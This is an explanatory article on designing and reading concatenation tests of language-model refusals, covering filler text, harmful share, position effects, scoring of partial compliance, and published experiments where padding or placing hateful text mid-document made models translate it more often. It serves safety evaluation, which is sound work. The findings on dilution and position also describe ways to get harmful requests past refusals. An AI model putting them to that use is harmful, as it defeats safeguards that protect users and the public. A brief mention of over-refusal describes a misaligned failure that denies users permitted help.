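# Testing whether a language model's refusal depends on the whole prompt or on its leading content

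## Refusals, prompts and the question the test asks

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to turn down certain requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. A response that declines the user's request is a refusal, and one that carries it out is compliance. Researchers often check this training by sending a model harmful requests one at a time and counting the refusals. But a model that refuses a request sent alone may comply, or refuse differently, when the same request arrives with other text. To find out what in the prompt the refusal depends on, some experimenters join two or more pieces of text into one prompt in a chosen order (concatenation) and observe what happens to the refusal.

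Suppose a model refuses a request for practical help with a violent crime when the request comes alone. An experimenter then adds a harmless paragraph about the history of bridges before or after the request. The added paragraph is unrelated to the crime and does not change what the user wants. Benign text that an experimenter adds only for the test is filler. What should the model do with the combined prompt?

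The model should clearly go on refusing, since the help would be as dangerous as before. If the paragraph comes with a harmless task, such as summarising it, the model can do that task and decline the rest, which is partial compliance. Published policy supports this. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safe completion. That rule depends on the kind of instruction and makes no reference to its place in the message. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version in which models should look beyond specific instructions to human intentions, with harm minimization as one of five core values. An instruction's position matters no more under the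 new version, but the surrounding text may matter more because it is often the only evidence of what the user intends.

Harmful words in a prompt do not always call for a refusal, either. Someone may paste in a hateful passage and ask for a translation, and *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studies such cases. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed models to transform restricted material that a user supplies, except sexual content involving minors. The paragraph about bridges avoids these difficulties because it gives no new evidence of intent and does not turn the request into quoted material. The right answer therefore stays the same, and a change in the response points to something about the model.

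### What the model receives

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, building the response one token at a time.

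Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat, too, is a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. The chat template supplies fixed tokens that mark who is speaking, where the user's message ends and where the reply begins. Templates differ even between models that share a base. The guide shows two models derived from the same Mistral model that use different markers, and warns that the wrong ones would make either model perform much worse. Many templates end with tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and without these a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A system message, in which the developer tells the model how to act, usually comes at the beginning, so filler that an experimenter puts "first" is often first only within the user's message, with other text before it.

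Information passes between tokens through attention. At each layer, each token takes in a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, while a mask blocks later ones. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*) point out that the chat template's markers before the user's text therefore can't hold any information from it, while the markers after it can gather information from all of it. These closing markers also come immediately before the reply, and Leong and colleagues hypothesise that they heavily influence whether a model refuses.

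The same reasoning applies to filler, whose effect depends on whether it comes before or after the request. If the paragraph about bridges comes after, no token of the request can draw on it, so the model's internal representation of the request is unchanged and only the later tokens differ. If the paragraph comes first, every token of the request can draw on it, and the representation of the request may shift.

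In both orders, the closing markers can attend to the harmful request, so the attention mechanism doesn't prevent a model from detecting it. But the request may still get very little weight. Attention weights add up to one, so each added paragraph can reduce the request's share. Whether a few harmful tokens keep a large weight among thousands of harmless ones depends on what the model learned in training.

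### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and to the chat versions their developers had trained for safety. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6 percent of the instructions, and the chat version for none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4 and 2.1 percent.

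Developers train a language model in stages to answer some prompts and refuse others. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model prompts with the responses they want, including refusals, and adjust it to make those responses more probable. A further stage trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes responses and receives a reward that reflects which ones people prefer. Direct preference optimization instead learns from pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model.

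What a model learns about mixed prompts depends on what its developers reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's older practice as a yes-or-no decision, in which the model should comply fully with a safe prompt and refuse an unsafe one. They found this brittle. OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 answered one prompt in full but flatly refused another that sought the same information in more malicious-sounding words.

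Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the response. The safety score, *s*, runs from 0 for a serious violation of policy to 1 for a response that keeps to it, the helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. If a prompt joins a harmless task to a dangerous one, a response that does both gets no reward, because *s* is 0. Declining both is safe but less helpful than it could be. The best reward should go to a model that does the harmless task and declines the other, with an explanation or a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made responses safer where a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on plainly malicious requests. A recent model may well therefore comply partially in a concatenation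 test, and a researcher who sorts responses only into refusals and compliance will misdescribe that result.

Neither method specifies which part of a prompt should trigger a refusal. A training prompt that consists of a single harmful request both begins and ends with that request, so a model that has learned to react to any harmful part and a model that has learned to react only to the opening sentence would both correctly refuse it. Their behavior can differ only on prompts that contain something besides the harmful request.

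### The start of the prompt and the start of the response

A prompt and its response form one sequence, with two places that people might call its beginning. The prompt's tokens are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the response's tokens are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The leading content is the text at the start of the prompt, from *x*₁ onward. The response opening is the first few tokens the model writes, from *y*₁ onward. The rest of the prompt and the template's closing markers lie between them.

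The best-known finding in this area is that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues named this condition shallow safety alignment, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models in these terms. The finding does not establish which part of the prompt causes the effect. A model could draw on every word of a long prompt and express the result in its first two tokens, or it could react only to the first sentence of the prompt and still maintain its refusal throughout the reply.

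The leading content of a prompt is easy to confuse with the opening tokens of a response, partly because papers use similar terms for different things. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, a "prefix" is everything that precedes the next token, including the prompt, while Qi and colleagues use "refusal prefix" for a phrase such as "I cannot" at the start of the response. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls the first few tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens". In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), "Safety Tokens" are by default the template markers that open the assistant's turn. These normally come just before the reply, but the researchers also insert them partway through a response to read the model's internal signs of harmfulness there. A reader could mistake findings about all of these for evidence about the leading content, which is the part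 of the prompt farthest from the reply.

Experimenters can change the beginning of the user's message and the beginning of the model's reply independently. The Hugging Face guide describes prefilling, in which a developer writes the first characters of the reply, for instance to obtain a particular data format, and the model continues from there. The user's message stays the same. Adding filler to the front of the message changes its leading content, but the model still writes its own first word.

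### Four candidate answers

What, then, might a refusal depend on? There are four simple possibilities.

- Refusal follows any harmful part. One harmful request is enough, wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it.
- Refusal follows the first part. The model reacts to the leading content, so that a harmless opening can let a harmful request through later on.
- Refusal follows the last part. The text nearest to the reply decides, and a harmless ending can cover for what came before.
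- Refusal follows the harmful share, which is the fraction of the prompt's words or tokens that belongs to the harmful part. Filler lowers this share (dilution), and it makes no difference on which side of the request the filler goes.

Given the written policies, one would hope for the first of these. The last two are somewhat plausible because of how models work. The end of the user's text is next to the closing markers, and since attention weights add up to one, a small request could get lost in a large document. The case for the leading content is weaker. Every later token can draw on the opening of a prompt, so the opening could affect how the model represents everything after it. But the idea probably owes some of its appeal to the finding about the response opening, which does not support it.

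None of this settles the question, and more than one of the four possibilities could be true. A model might react to any harmful part of a short prompt, but react to the proportion of harmful content only when the prompt reaches several thousand tokens. Two models from different developers might also follow different rules.

### Short tests and long prompts

The answer matters because many safety tests use prompts on which all four possibilities give the same result. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a test set in Kazakh, has 5,717 prompts that average six words and run to at most sixteen. In the 1,250 exchanges that *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) analyses, the median prompt is 21 tokens, or 95 characters. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compared five collections and found median lengths of 55 to 136 characters in three of them (Aegis, BeaverTails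 and AILuminate) but more than 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. Length alone does not make a prompt mixed, because a long, detailed harmful scenario can have a harmful share close to 100 percent.

*State of AI* (2026) examined traffic up to November 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. The average prompt had grown about fourfold, from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and a typical request now asked the model to work on material the user had supplied, such as code, documents or transcripts. Programming accounts for most of the growth. Requests about code routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, while other categories stayed fairly flat, and OpenRouter's customers lean towards software developers. The average is therefore a poor guide to the length of an ordinary chat message, but it is more relevant to agents, which are models that carry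 out long tasks with tools. Agents take in far more text than they produce. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* cites a figure from the agent company Manus of 100 input tokens for each output token.

A 21-token harmful request makes up about a third of one percent of a 6,000-token prompt. If the model refuses whenever any part of a prompt is harmful, it will refuse this request just as it does when the request appears alone. But it may also over-refuse, meaning it refuses a harmless request, such as one from an analyst who pastes in a long log containing one offensive line. If refusal depends on the harmful share of the prompt, a long document can weaken it, even unintentionally. A jailbreak, which is an input made to get a model to comply with a request it is trained to refuse, might then succeed more because of its length than because of its intended trick. We cannot distinguish these cases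 using scores from single short requests, because those scores measure refusal only when the harmful share is 100 percent.

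## How a concatenation test is designed and read

Researchers were adding irrelevant text to inputs and watching the output before chat assistants existed. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied filters that give each word in an email a weight and block the email if the total weight passes a threshold. Adding 150 or fewer words common in ordinary mail could get half of the blocked spam through. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. The sixteen models' average F1 score, which measures how far a model's answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75 to 36 percent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues made such checks part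 of CheckList, a general method for testing language software.

A concatenation test combines two kinds of test from CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output, such as adding filler to a harmful request. A directional test changes the input in a way that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a harmful request to a harmless text should make a refusal more likely.

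A model's output can change even when an edit isn't designed to fool it. When Ribeiro and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph in a reading test, the model failed the invariance test in 9.8 percent of cases. They also asked two models to judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates, and reversing the order of each pair changed 4.4 percent of one model's verdicts and 2.2 percent of the other's. These models were small by today's standards, so the figures are weak evidence about current chat assistants. But they are a reason to expect some change in any such test, and to ask how much of it is meaningful.

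### Notation and predictions

H is the harmful text and B is the benign text. H+B is the prompt with the harmful text first, and B+H is the prompt with the benign text first. R(x) is the probability that the model refuses prompt x. A researcher estimates it by sending many prompts of that form and counting the refusals.

Suppose a model scores each part of a prompt for harmfulness, from 0 to 1, combines the scores, and refuses if the result passes a threshold. Each of the four candidate answers is then a different rule for combining the scores. If any harmful part triggers refusal, the model takes the maximum score. If the first or last part determines refusal, the model uses only that part's score. If the harmful share of the prompt determines refusal, the model averages the scores, weighted by the length of each part. These rules are useful because they lead to different predictions, even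 if no language model does this calculation.

| Rule | H | B | H+B | B+H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over parts | refuse | comply | refuse | refuse |
| First part | refuse | comply | refuse | comply |
| Last part | refuse | comply | comply | refuse |
| Average over parts | refuse | comply | refuse if the harmful share is large enough | same as H+B |

Comparing H+B with B+H identifies a model that attends to one end of the prompt. When the filler is short, the comparison does not distinguish the maximum rule from the average rule, because both predict refusal in either order. To tell them apart, a researcher has to make the filler longer and see whether the model still refuses.

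*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) proposed using the maximum rule to counter good words. Each email is cut into segments and treated as spam if at least one segment is spam. However many good words a spammer adds, the segment with the advertisement still looks like an advertisement. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge reasoned that spammers usually put the added words at the beginning or end to keep the message legible, so one of their methods cuts the email in half.

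### How an average loses a harmful request

Under the average rule, the least intuitive of the four, adding filler can change a refusal to compliance. Suppose a prompt has *n* equal parts, one harmful with a score of 0.9 and the rest filler with a score of 0. The average is 0.9/*n*. If the threshold is 0.2, the model refuses a prompt of four parts (0.9/4 = 0.225) and complies with a prompt of five parts (0.9/5 = 0.18), even though the harmful request is word for word the same in both.

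The model would stop refusing when the harmful share of the prompt dropped below 0.2/0.9, or about 22 percent. It would refuse a 50-token request until the whole prompt reached 225 tokens. A 21-token request in a 6,000-token prompt, the case considered earlier, would give an average score of about 0.003, so the model would not refuse.

These figures depend on the filler's score. If the filler scores 0.05 instead of 0, five parts average 0.22 and the model still refuses. A sixth part lowers the average to 0.19, which is below the threshold. If the filler scores 0.25, the average never falls below the threshold, so the model refuses however long the prompt becomes. It would also refuse the filler alone, which is one reason to measure R(B) instead of assuming it is close to zero.

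Dilution in this sense differs from what happened to the spam filters, which added up their weights. Neutral words have a weight of zero, so no number of them changes the total, and only words with negative weights (signs of ordinary mail) can lower it. If long but neutral filler weakens a refusal, that points to something like an average, but if only text that positively suggests innocence weakens it, a sum is the better description.

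Many mixing experiments can't separate the effect of diluting the unwanted content from the effect of adding good words. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Webb and others in which four spam filters reached accuracies as high as 98 percent on ordinary email but only 50 to 75 percent on spam combined with portions of legitimate messages. Some mixtures had twice as much spam as legitimate text, and others had the reverse. The legitimate text both lowered the share of spam and added many good words, so the results don't show which change reduced accuracy.

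### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 prompts of each form and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration. The predictions for the mixed prompts assume that a model refuses them as often as H alone if it reacts to the harmful part, and as often as B alone if it reacts to the benign part.

| Prompt | Refusals out of 200 | Estimated R | Maximum predicts | First part predicts | Last part predicts |
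|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 190 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| H+B | 186 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B+H | 120 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| B | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The order effect is the difference between the two mixed prompts, R(H+B) − R(B+H), which is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.93 × 0.07/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.039.

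A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.25 to 0.41. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the order effect. By the same method, the difference of 0.02 between H and H+B has an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.07, so there is no good evidence that filler after the request has an effect.

This model follows none of the four rules. The maximum rule is right about H+B but predicts far too many refusals for B+H. The last-part rule gets the direction of the order effect wrong. The average rule allows any level of refusal in the mixed prompts as long as it is the same in both orders, but here it differs. The first-part rule correctly predicts that a harmless opening reduces refusals, but it also predicts that almost all of them will disappear, and 120 of the 200 remain.

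One can conclude only that the leading content has an influence, because at least two different explanations fit these numbers. The first is that the model reacts only to the opening for some requests and to any harmful part for the rest. If *p* is the fraction of requests for which it reacts only to the opening, then 0.02*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*) = 0.60, and *p* is about 0.38. The second is that a harmless opening makes the model somewhat less likely to refuse each request. The researcher can distinguish between them by sending each B+H prompt many times. If the first explanation is right, the model will refuse some requests nearly always and others nearly never, whereas if the second is right, most requests will have a refusal rate near 0.60.

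### Why the same requests should appear in every condition

The interval above is calculated as if the two mixed conditions used different requests. Using different requests would be a weak design, because if the 200 in H+B happened to be more blatant than the 200 in B+H, the model would refuse more of them whatever the order. Using the same 200 requests in every condition rules this out as an explanation for a difference in refusal rates.

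Pairing also shows which answers changed. Suppose the model refuses 120 of the requests in both orders, 66 only when the harmful text comes first, none only when it comes second, and 14 in neither order. The totals and the order effect of 0.33 are the same as before, but the interval narrows modestly, to about 0.26 to 0.40. The direction of the changes is more interesting than the added precision. All 66 go the same way, and the researcher can read those requests to look for what they have in common. Pairing would not narrow the interval if the model's responses to the two orders were independent, but that would be surprising when the requests are the same.

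Some answers will change even if the prompt does not, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If every request has a 95 percent chance of being refused, two identical runs will disagree on about 9.5 percent of requests (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 19 out of 200. Running H twice measures this background noise. The second run also matters if a researcher keeps only the 190 requests that the model refused in the first run of H, since the others have no refusal to lose. At the same 95 percent chance, the model will comply with nine or ten of those 190 when they are run again without filler, and a researcher who skipped that run could wrongly attribute such changes to the filler.

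### Controls and the explanations they remove

Swapping the order is the most basic control, and an experiment by Jia and Liang shows what can go wrong without it. They retrained a reading model on paragraphs that ended with a misleading sentence. Its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its 75.1 on ordinary ones. When they moved the misleading sentence to the beginning and also changed the set of false answers, the score was only 39.2. They concluded that the model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the kind of false answer used in training. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to position. A refusal test should change only the order.

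Long filler both lowers the harmful share of a prompt and lengthens it, and a model might handle any long prompt badly, whatever its harmful share. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs an undiluted prompt of the same length, for example one that repeats the harmful text until it is as long as the padded prompt. Under the average rule, five copies of a request that scores 0.9 still average 0.9, so the model refuses. If the model refuses the repeated version but complies with the padded one, length alone can't explain the difference. The control is imperfect because repetition also gives the model more chances to detect the request, and because such a repetitive prompt is unusual in itself.

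The filler may not be neutral. Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, apparently because so many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. A paragraph about bridges might likewise affect refusals through its topic or formal style, and a researcher who used no other filler would mistake this for an effect of filler in general. It is better to use several kinds, such as encyclopedia prose, computer code and unrelated harmless questions, and to report the results for each. If refusals fall by about the same amount with all of them, the content of the filler probably matters little.

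A researcher who tests several fillers should not report only the one that did the most damage. In the main test by Jia and Liang, each example could have up to five misleading sentences, and the score counted the one that led to the worst answer. When people took the test under that rule, their score fell by 13.1 points, compared with only 3.4 when one sentence was picked at random. Most of the larger drop came from ordinary slips, which people had more chances to make over five attempts. The same problem arises with refusals. If a model complies with a request 5 percent of the time regardless of filler, the chance of at least one compliance in five independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Counting only the worst of five fillers would therefore make filler appear to raise compliance from 5 to 23 percent when it has no effect.

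A missing refusal might also mean that the model overlooked the request or could not do what it asked. One check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to list every request in the prompt. It may be better to replace the harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and difficulty in the same place. If the model fails to answer the harmless request 40 percent of the time and fails to refuse the harmful one about as often, safety training may have nothing to do with the missing refusals. Padding can also cause refusals for reasons other than safety, and the harmless request can reveal those too.

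Finally, the tester has to check that the added text leaves the right answer unchanged. Jia and Liang had crowdworkers remove sentences that contradicted the correct answer, then examined 100 model failures by hand. In one of them, the added sentence could reasonably be read as answering the question. The risk is greater with refusals, because context is often a legitimate reason to respond differently. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display could be planning a celebration or building explosives. A preceding paragraph about a town's safety permit would properly make a model more willing to help, so requests like this are unsuitable as H. It is safer to take H from the categories that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists as red lines, such as help with acts of violence or with building weapons of mass destruction, where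 no harmless paragraph should change the response.

### What developers want a model to do with a mixed prompt

To score the responses, a researcher has to know what the model should have done. Under the 2025 Spec, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the remaining instructions, or refuse if it cannot proceed. OpenAI wrote this about instructions in general rather than harmful ones in particular, but it most naturally calls for partial compliance when a prompt has an acceptable and an unacceptable part.

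It is less clear whether the model must mention the part that it leaves out. Under the Spec, models should typically ignore inapplicable instructions, including those that conflict with a higher authority such as OpenAI's own rules. On that wording, a model could summarise the paragraph about bridges and silently skip the harmful request without breaking a rule. But the demand to be explicit suggests that the model should say what it left out. It would be safer not to base a scoring scheme on either reading.

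Two further rules in the same document affect how to join the texts. First, instructions inside quoted text or tool output have no authority by default. If the experimenter puts H between quotation marks or inside a pasted document, the model should ignore it, and the test no longer measures refusal of a user's request. Second, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same source if the two conflict, although the categories that call for refusal do not depend on position. If the filler ends with a demand to answer nothing else, it would create an order effect that reflects only obedience to that demand. The harmless task therefore has to be one that the model could carry out alongside the harmful one.

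OpenAI's 29 October 2026 version of the Spec probably keeps this approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found the same red lines and fundamentally the same order of authority. The new version covers safer alternatives in more detail and makes honesty and transparency one of the five values, which seems to favour openly stating what the model has declined. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. A mixed prompt is difficult when answering the harmless part would help with the harmful one, because the model can't simply do one and decline the other.

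Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A scoring scheme taken from OpenAI's rules may therefore not fit Claude exactly, and a comparison between the two companies' models should use categories that do not depend on either document.

### Scoring the responses

For each reply, the researcher records separately how the model handled the harmless task and how it handled the harmful request.

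| Harmless task | Harmful request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| not done | openly declined | refusal |
| done | openly declined | partial compliance |
| done | not mentioned | omission |
| done | carried out | compliance |
| not done | carried out | compliance with the harmful part only |

Partial compliance is acceptable, and it is the best available response to most mixed prompts. An omission also gives the user no harmful help, but it isn't a refusal. The reply doesn't show whether the model detected the harmful request and left it unanswered or failed to detect it. Counting omissions as refusals could therefore credit safety training for a failure to detect the request, and counting them as compliance would report harm that never occurred.

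Automatic scoring can easily confuse these categories. A program that searches replies for phrases like "I can't help" will find them in both refusals and partial compliance. It may also find one at the start of a reply that then gives the harmful help. The person or model labelling the responses has to read each one in full and consider how it handles both tasks.

The choice of labels can reverse the meaning of a result. In a version of the invented example where the filler came with a harmless task, the model gave 120 full refusals to the B+H prompts and 80 other replies. If all 80 contain the harmful help, the harmless opening has raised harmful compliance from 5 percent, the rate for H alone, to 40 percent. But the 80 might instead consist of 64 that do the harmless task and openly decline the harmful request, 6 that do the harmless task and don't mention the request, and 10 that give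 the harmful help. Harmful compliance is then 5 percent, the same as for H alone. In both cases R(B+H) is 0.60 and the order effect is 0.33. In the second case, though, the order has changed only how the model turns the request down, and a report that gave R without the rate of harmful compliance would make a safe model look dangerous.

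## Experiments that vary the share and position of harmful text

An experimenter can ask a model to translate a document that contains a hateful passage, and vary only how much of the document is harmful or where the harmful text appears. The harmful text is material to translate rather than a request, so the experimenter observes whether the model still translates the document.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026), Junjie Chu, Yiting Qu and colleagues measured how often nine models continue with a harmless task when all of the supplied text is harmful. They then varied the length, share, position and diversity of the harmful text on six of those models.

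### Harmless tasks on harmful passages

Chu and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write 50 harmful questions in each of ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and five answers to each question. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that flags violations of OpenAI's policies, marked 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. These answers, averaging about 311 tokens, became the test passages. Two annotators read 400 of them and judged them all harmful. The researchers also compared 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with machine-rewritten versions. Each model produced harmful responses to the two sets at nearly the same rate, so machine-written passages seem a fair substitute for real ones.

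Each model received each passage with nine different tasks, for a total of 12,213 responses per model. Translating, polishing and summarising mainly transform the supplied text. Extending it, explaining it with examples and writing a story from it also draw on what the model already knows. Two tasks ask for posts about an invented ethnic group, in the passage's style or on its topic. The ninth asks for advice on spreading the passage's content to the public. Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless because the instructions break no rule when read without the passage, but that label is too generous for the ninth.

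The Moderation API also labelled the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 81 percent of a sample of 600. The table gives the share of responses that the API flagged, averaged over the nine tasks. The two right-hand columns give the average number of tasks, out of nine, in which a passage from each category led to a harmful response.

| Model | Harmful response rate | Hate (tasks out of 9) | Graphic violence (tasks out of 9) |
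|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.448 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 | 0.438 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna | 0.432 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.389 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemma | 0.118 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 | 0.087 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.043 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The task affected the rate of harmful responses about as much as the model did. On average, the nine models responded harmfully to 51 percent of passages when asked to translate them, 40 percent when asked to summarise them and 7 percent when asked to write posts on their topics. Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 96 percent of the passages.

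Chu and colleagues consider these failures. They argue that a professional translator would stop, citing a translators' code of ethics and the US conviction of a man whose support for Al Qaeda included translating extremist books and videos. But the Model Spec that OpenAI published about six weeks before the tested version of GPT-5.2 makes an exception for transforming text the user supplies, on the reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little from a transformed copy. Under the exception, models still should not add new disallowed material or refine dangerous details. Many of the translations that Chu and colleagues count as harmful may therefore be what OpenAI intended.

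OpenAI's exception can't explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2 also gave more harmful responses than the older GPT-4 Turbo when asked to extend the passage (0.354 against 0.120) or advise on spreading it (0.179 against 0.051), and the exception covers neither task. Some of the extensions may still be acceptable, because the classifier's violence category includes any text that depicts death or injury. The comparison is a reason to examine GPT-5.2's responses more closely, but it is weak evidence that the newer model is less safe overall.

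The dispute over policy matters less for finding out what a refusal depends on. Whatever a model should do with a hateful passage it is asked to translate, its response should not change because the passage comes fourth instead of second. The share of hateful text might reasonably affect the response, though, because a document with one hateful passage among several news stories looks more like a journalist's or a moderator's work than a page of pure abuse does.

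### Length and share

Chu and colleagues ran the controlled variations on Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, so the results on share and position do not cover newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. The harmful text came from the 94 passages in the hate category, which the models had handled most cautiously in the main evaluation. For the tests of length, share, position and diversity, they shortened each passage to about 100 tokens and took harmless segments of the same length from BBC and CNN news. Two annotators labelled every response because the automatic classifiers were also sensitive to the properties being tested.

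The first variation lengthened the text by repeating the same harmful passage, which kept the harmful share at 100 percent. On Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, repetition slightly lowered the rate of harmful translations because some replies expressed confusion about the repeated text, not because the models refused more often. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose by at most 0.078 and 0.211, respectively, when the text approached the researchers' maximum input length. The rise on Llama 2 may be noise, since it amounts to seven of about 90 passages and is the largest of several differences. The larger rise on Llama 3 is harder to attribute to noise.

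In the share experiment, every text had ten segments and about 1,000 tokens. At a share of 30 percent, for example, three copies of one harmful passage came first, followed by seven harmless segments. As the share rose from 10 to 100 percent, the rate of harmful translations fell by 0.489 on Gemma, 0.344 on Llama 2, 0.322 on GPT-4 Turbo and 0.289 on Llama 3, though not steadily at every step. Chance is a poor explanation for these falls, because even if the responses at the two shares were independent, the 95 percent interval for a difference between two groups of 90 would extend at most about 0.15 to each side.

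These four models translated a hateful passage more readily when it was a small part of the text. The share would have made no difference if any harmful part were enough to trigger a refusal, or if the models reacted only to the leading content, since the harmful passage came first at every share. The average rule correctly predicts at least the direction of the effect.

The lines for the remaining two models, one flat and one falling, can be misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at every share, so changing the share could hardly reduce its refusals. Chu and colleagues read Vicuna's responses and found that its output had mostly become unstable when the share was low, so its drop in harmful translations there is not good evidence of greater caution.

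Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the effect to share alone. The researchers raised the share by adding copies of one passage, so a higher share also gave the model more chances to detect the same words. The harmful part also always started at the beginning, so it reached the last segment only at 100 percent. If a model is especially sensitive to the end of the text, part of the fall between 10 and 100 percent could be due to position. Text length cannot be the cause, since it stayed at about 1,000 tokens throughout. A better design would scatter different harmful passages at random among the harmless ones.

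The lowest share in this experiment, 10 percent, is still high for a real long prompt. A 6,000-token prompt with that share would contain 600 tokens of harmful text, so the results give no direct evidence about a single harmful sentence in a document of that size.

### Position

Chu and colleagues varied position by putting one harmful passage among four harmless ones and moving it from first place to fifth. The harmful share stayed at 20 percent, so a model that averaged over the text would give the same result wherever the passage appeared.

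Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo were generally more likely to translate the harmful passage when it was in the middle than when it was at either end. Llama 3 translated it most often when it came third (a rate of 0.800), and Llama 2 when it came fourth (0.511). Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo translated it least often when it came last. The pattern was similar but weaker when the task was to write posts on the passage's topic.

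The model seems to use the whole text and give extra weight to both ends. This pattern does not fit a rule based only on the first segment or only on the last. If only the last segment mattered, for example, a harmful passage would get through as easily in first place as in third. The 0.800 figure is the highest of five positions, so it will tend to overstate the true rate, as the result for the worst of several fillers does. It is less reliable than the general finding that harmful passages get through more easily in the middle.

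On Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful translations became less common when the harmful passage was in the middle. Both models left the passage out and translated the rest of the text rather than refusing. Putting a passage in the middle can therefore raise the harmful response rate by avoiding a refusal, but also lower it by causing the model to skip the passage. If Llama 3 sometimes skipped the middle too, its harmful response rate would understate how much that position reduced refusals.

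Llama 3's 0.800 is not directly comparable with the main evaluation, where it produced almost no harmful responses to hateful passages in any of the nine tasks. Dilution probably explains some of the gap, but this experiment also used shorter passages and replaced the classifier with human annotators. The two kinds of label are not interchangeable. When GPT-3.5 Turbo translated the 94 full-length hateful passages in one of the variations, the annotators marked every translation as harmful, whereas the classifier had flagged only about 1.3 responses per passage across all nine tasks.

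### Varied harmful text and a request to check

Chu and colleagues varied the content of entirely harmful text, comparing repeated copies of one hateful passage with the same passage followed by different hateful ones. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations was 0.30 lower with five different passages than with five copies. Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 also translated the varied text less often, while the rates for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly changed.

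The share of harmful text can't explain this result, because it was 100 percent in both conditions. One explanation is that any harmful part is enough to trigger a refusal. If a model catches some hateful passages and misses others, five different passages give it more chances to catch one, while five copies of a passage it misses may add little. But the extra passages all came from a set of four that the researchers had put aside. If one of those four was especially blatant, it could have caused many of the additional refusals by itself. Drawing the extra passages from a larger set would test this.

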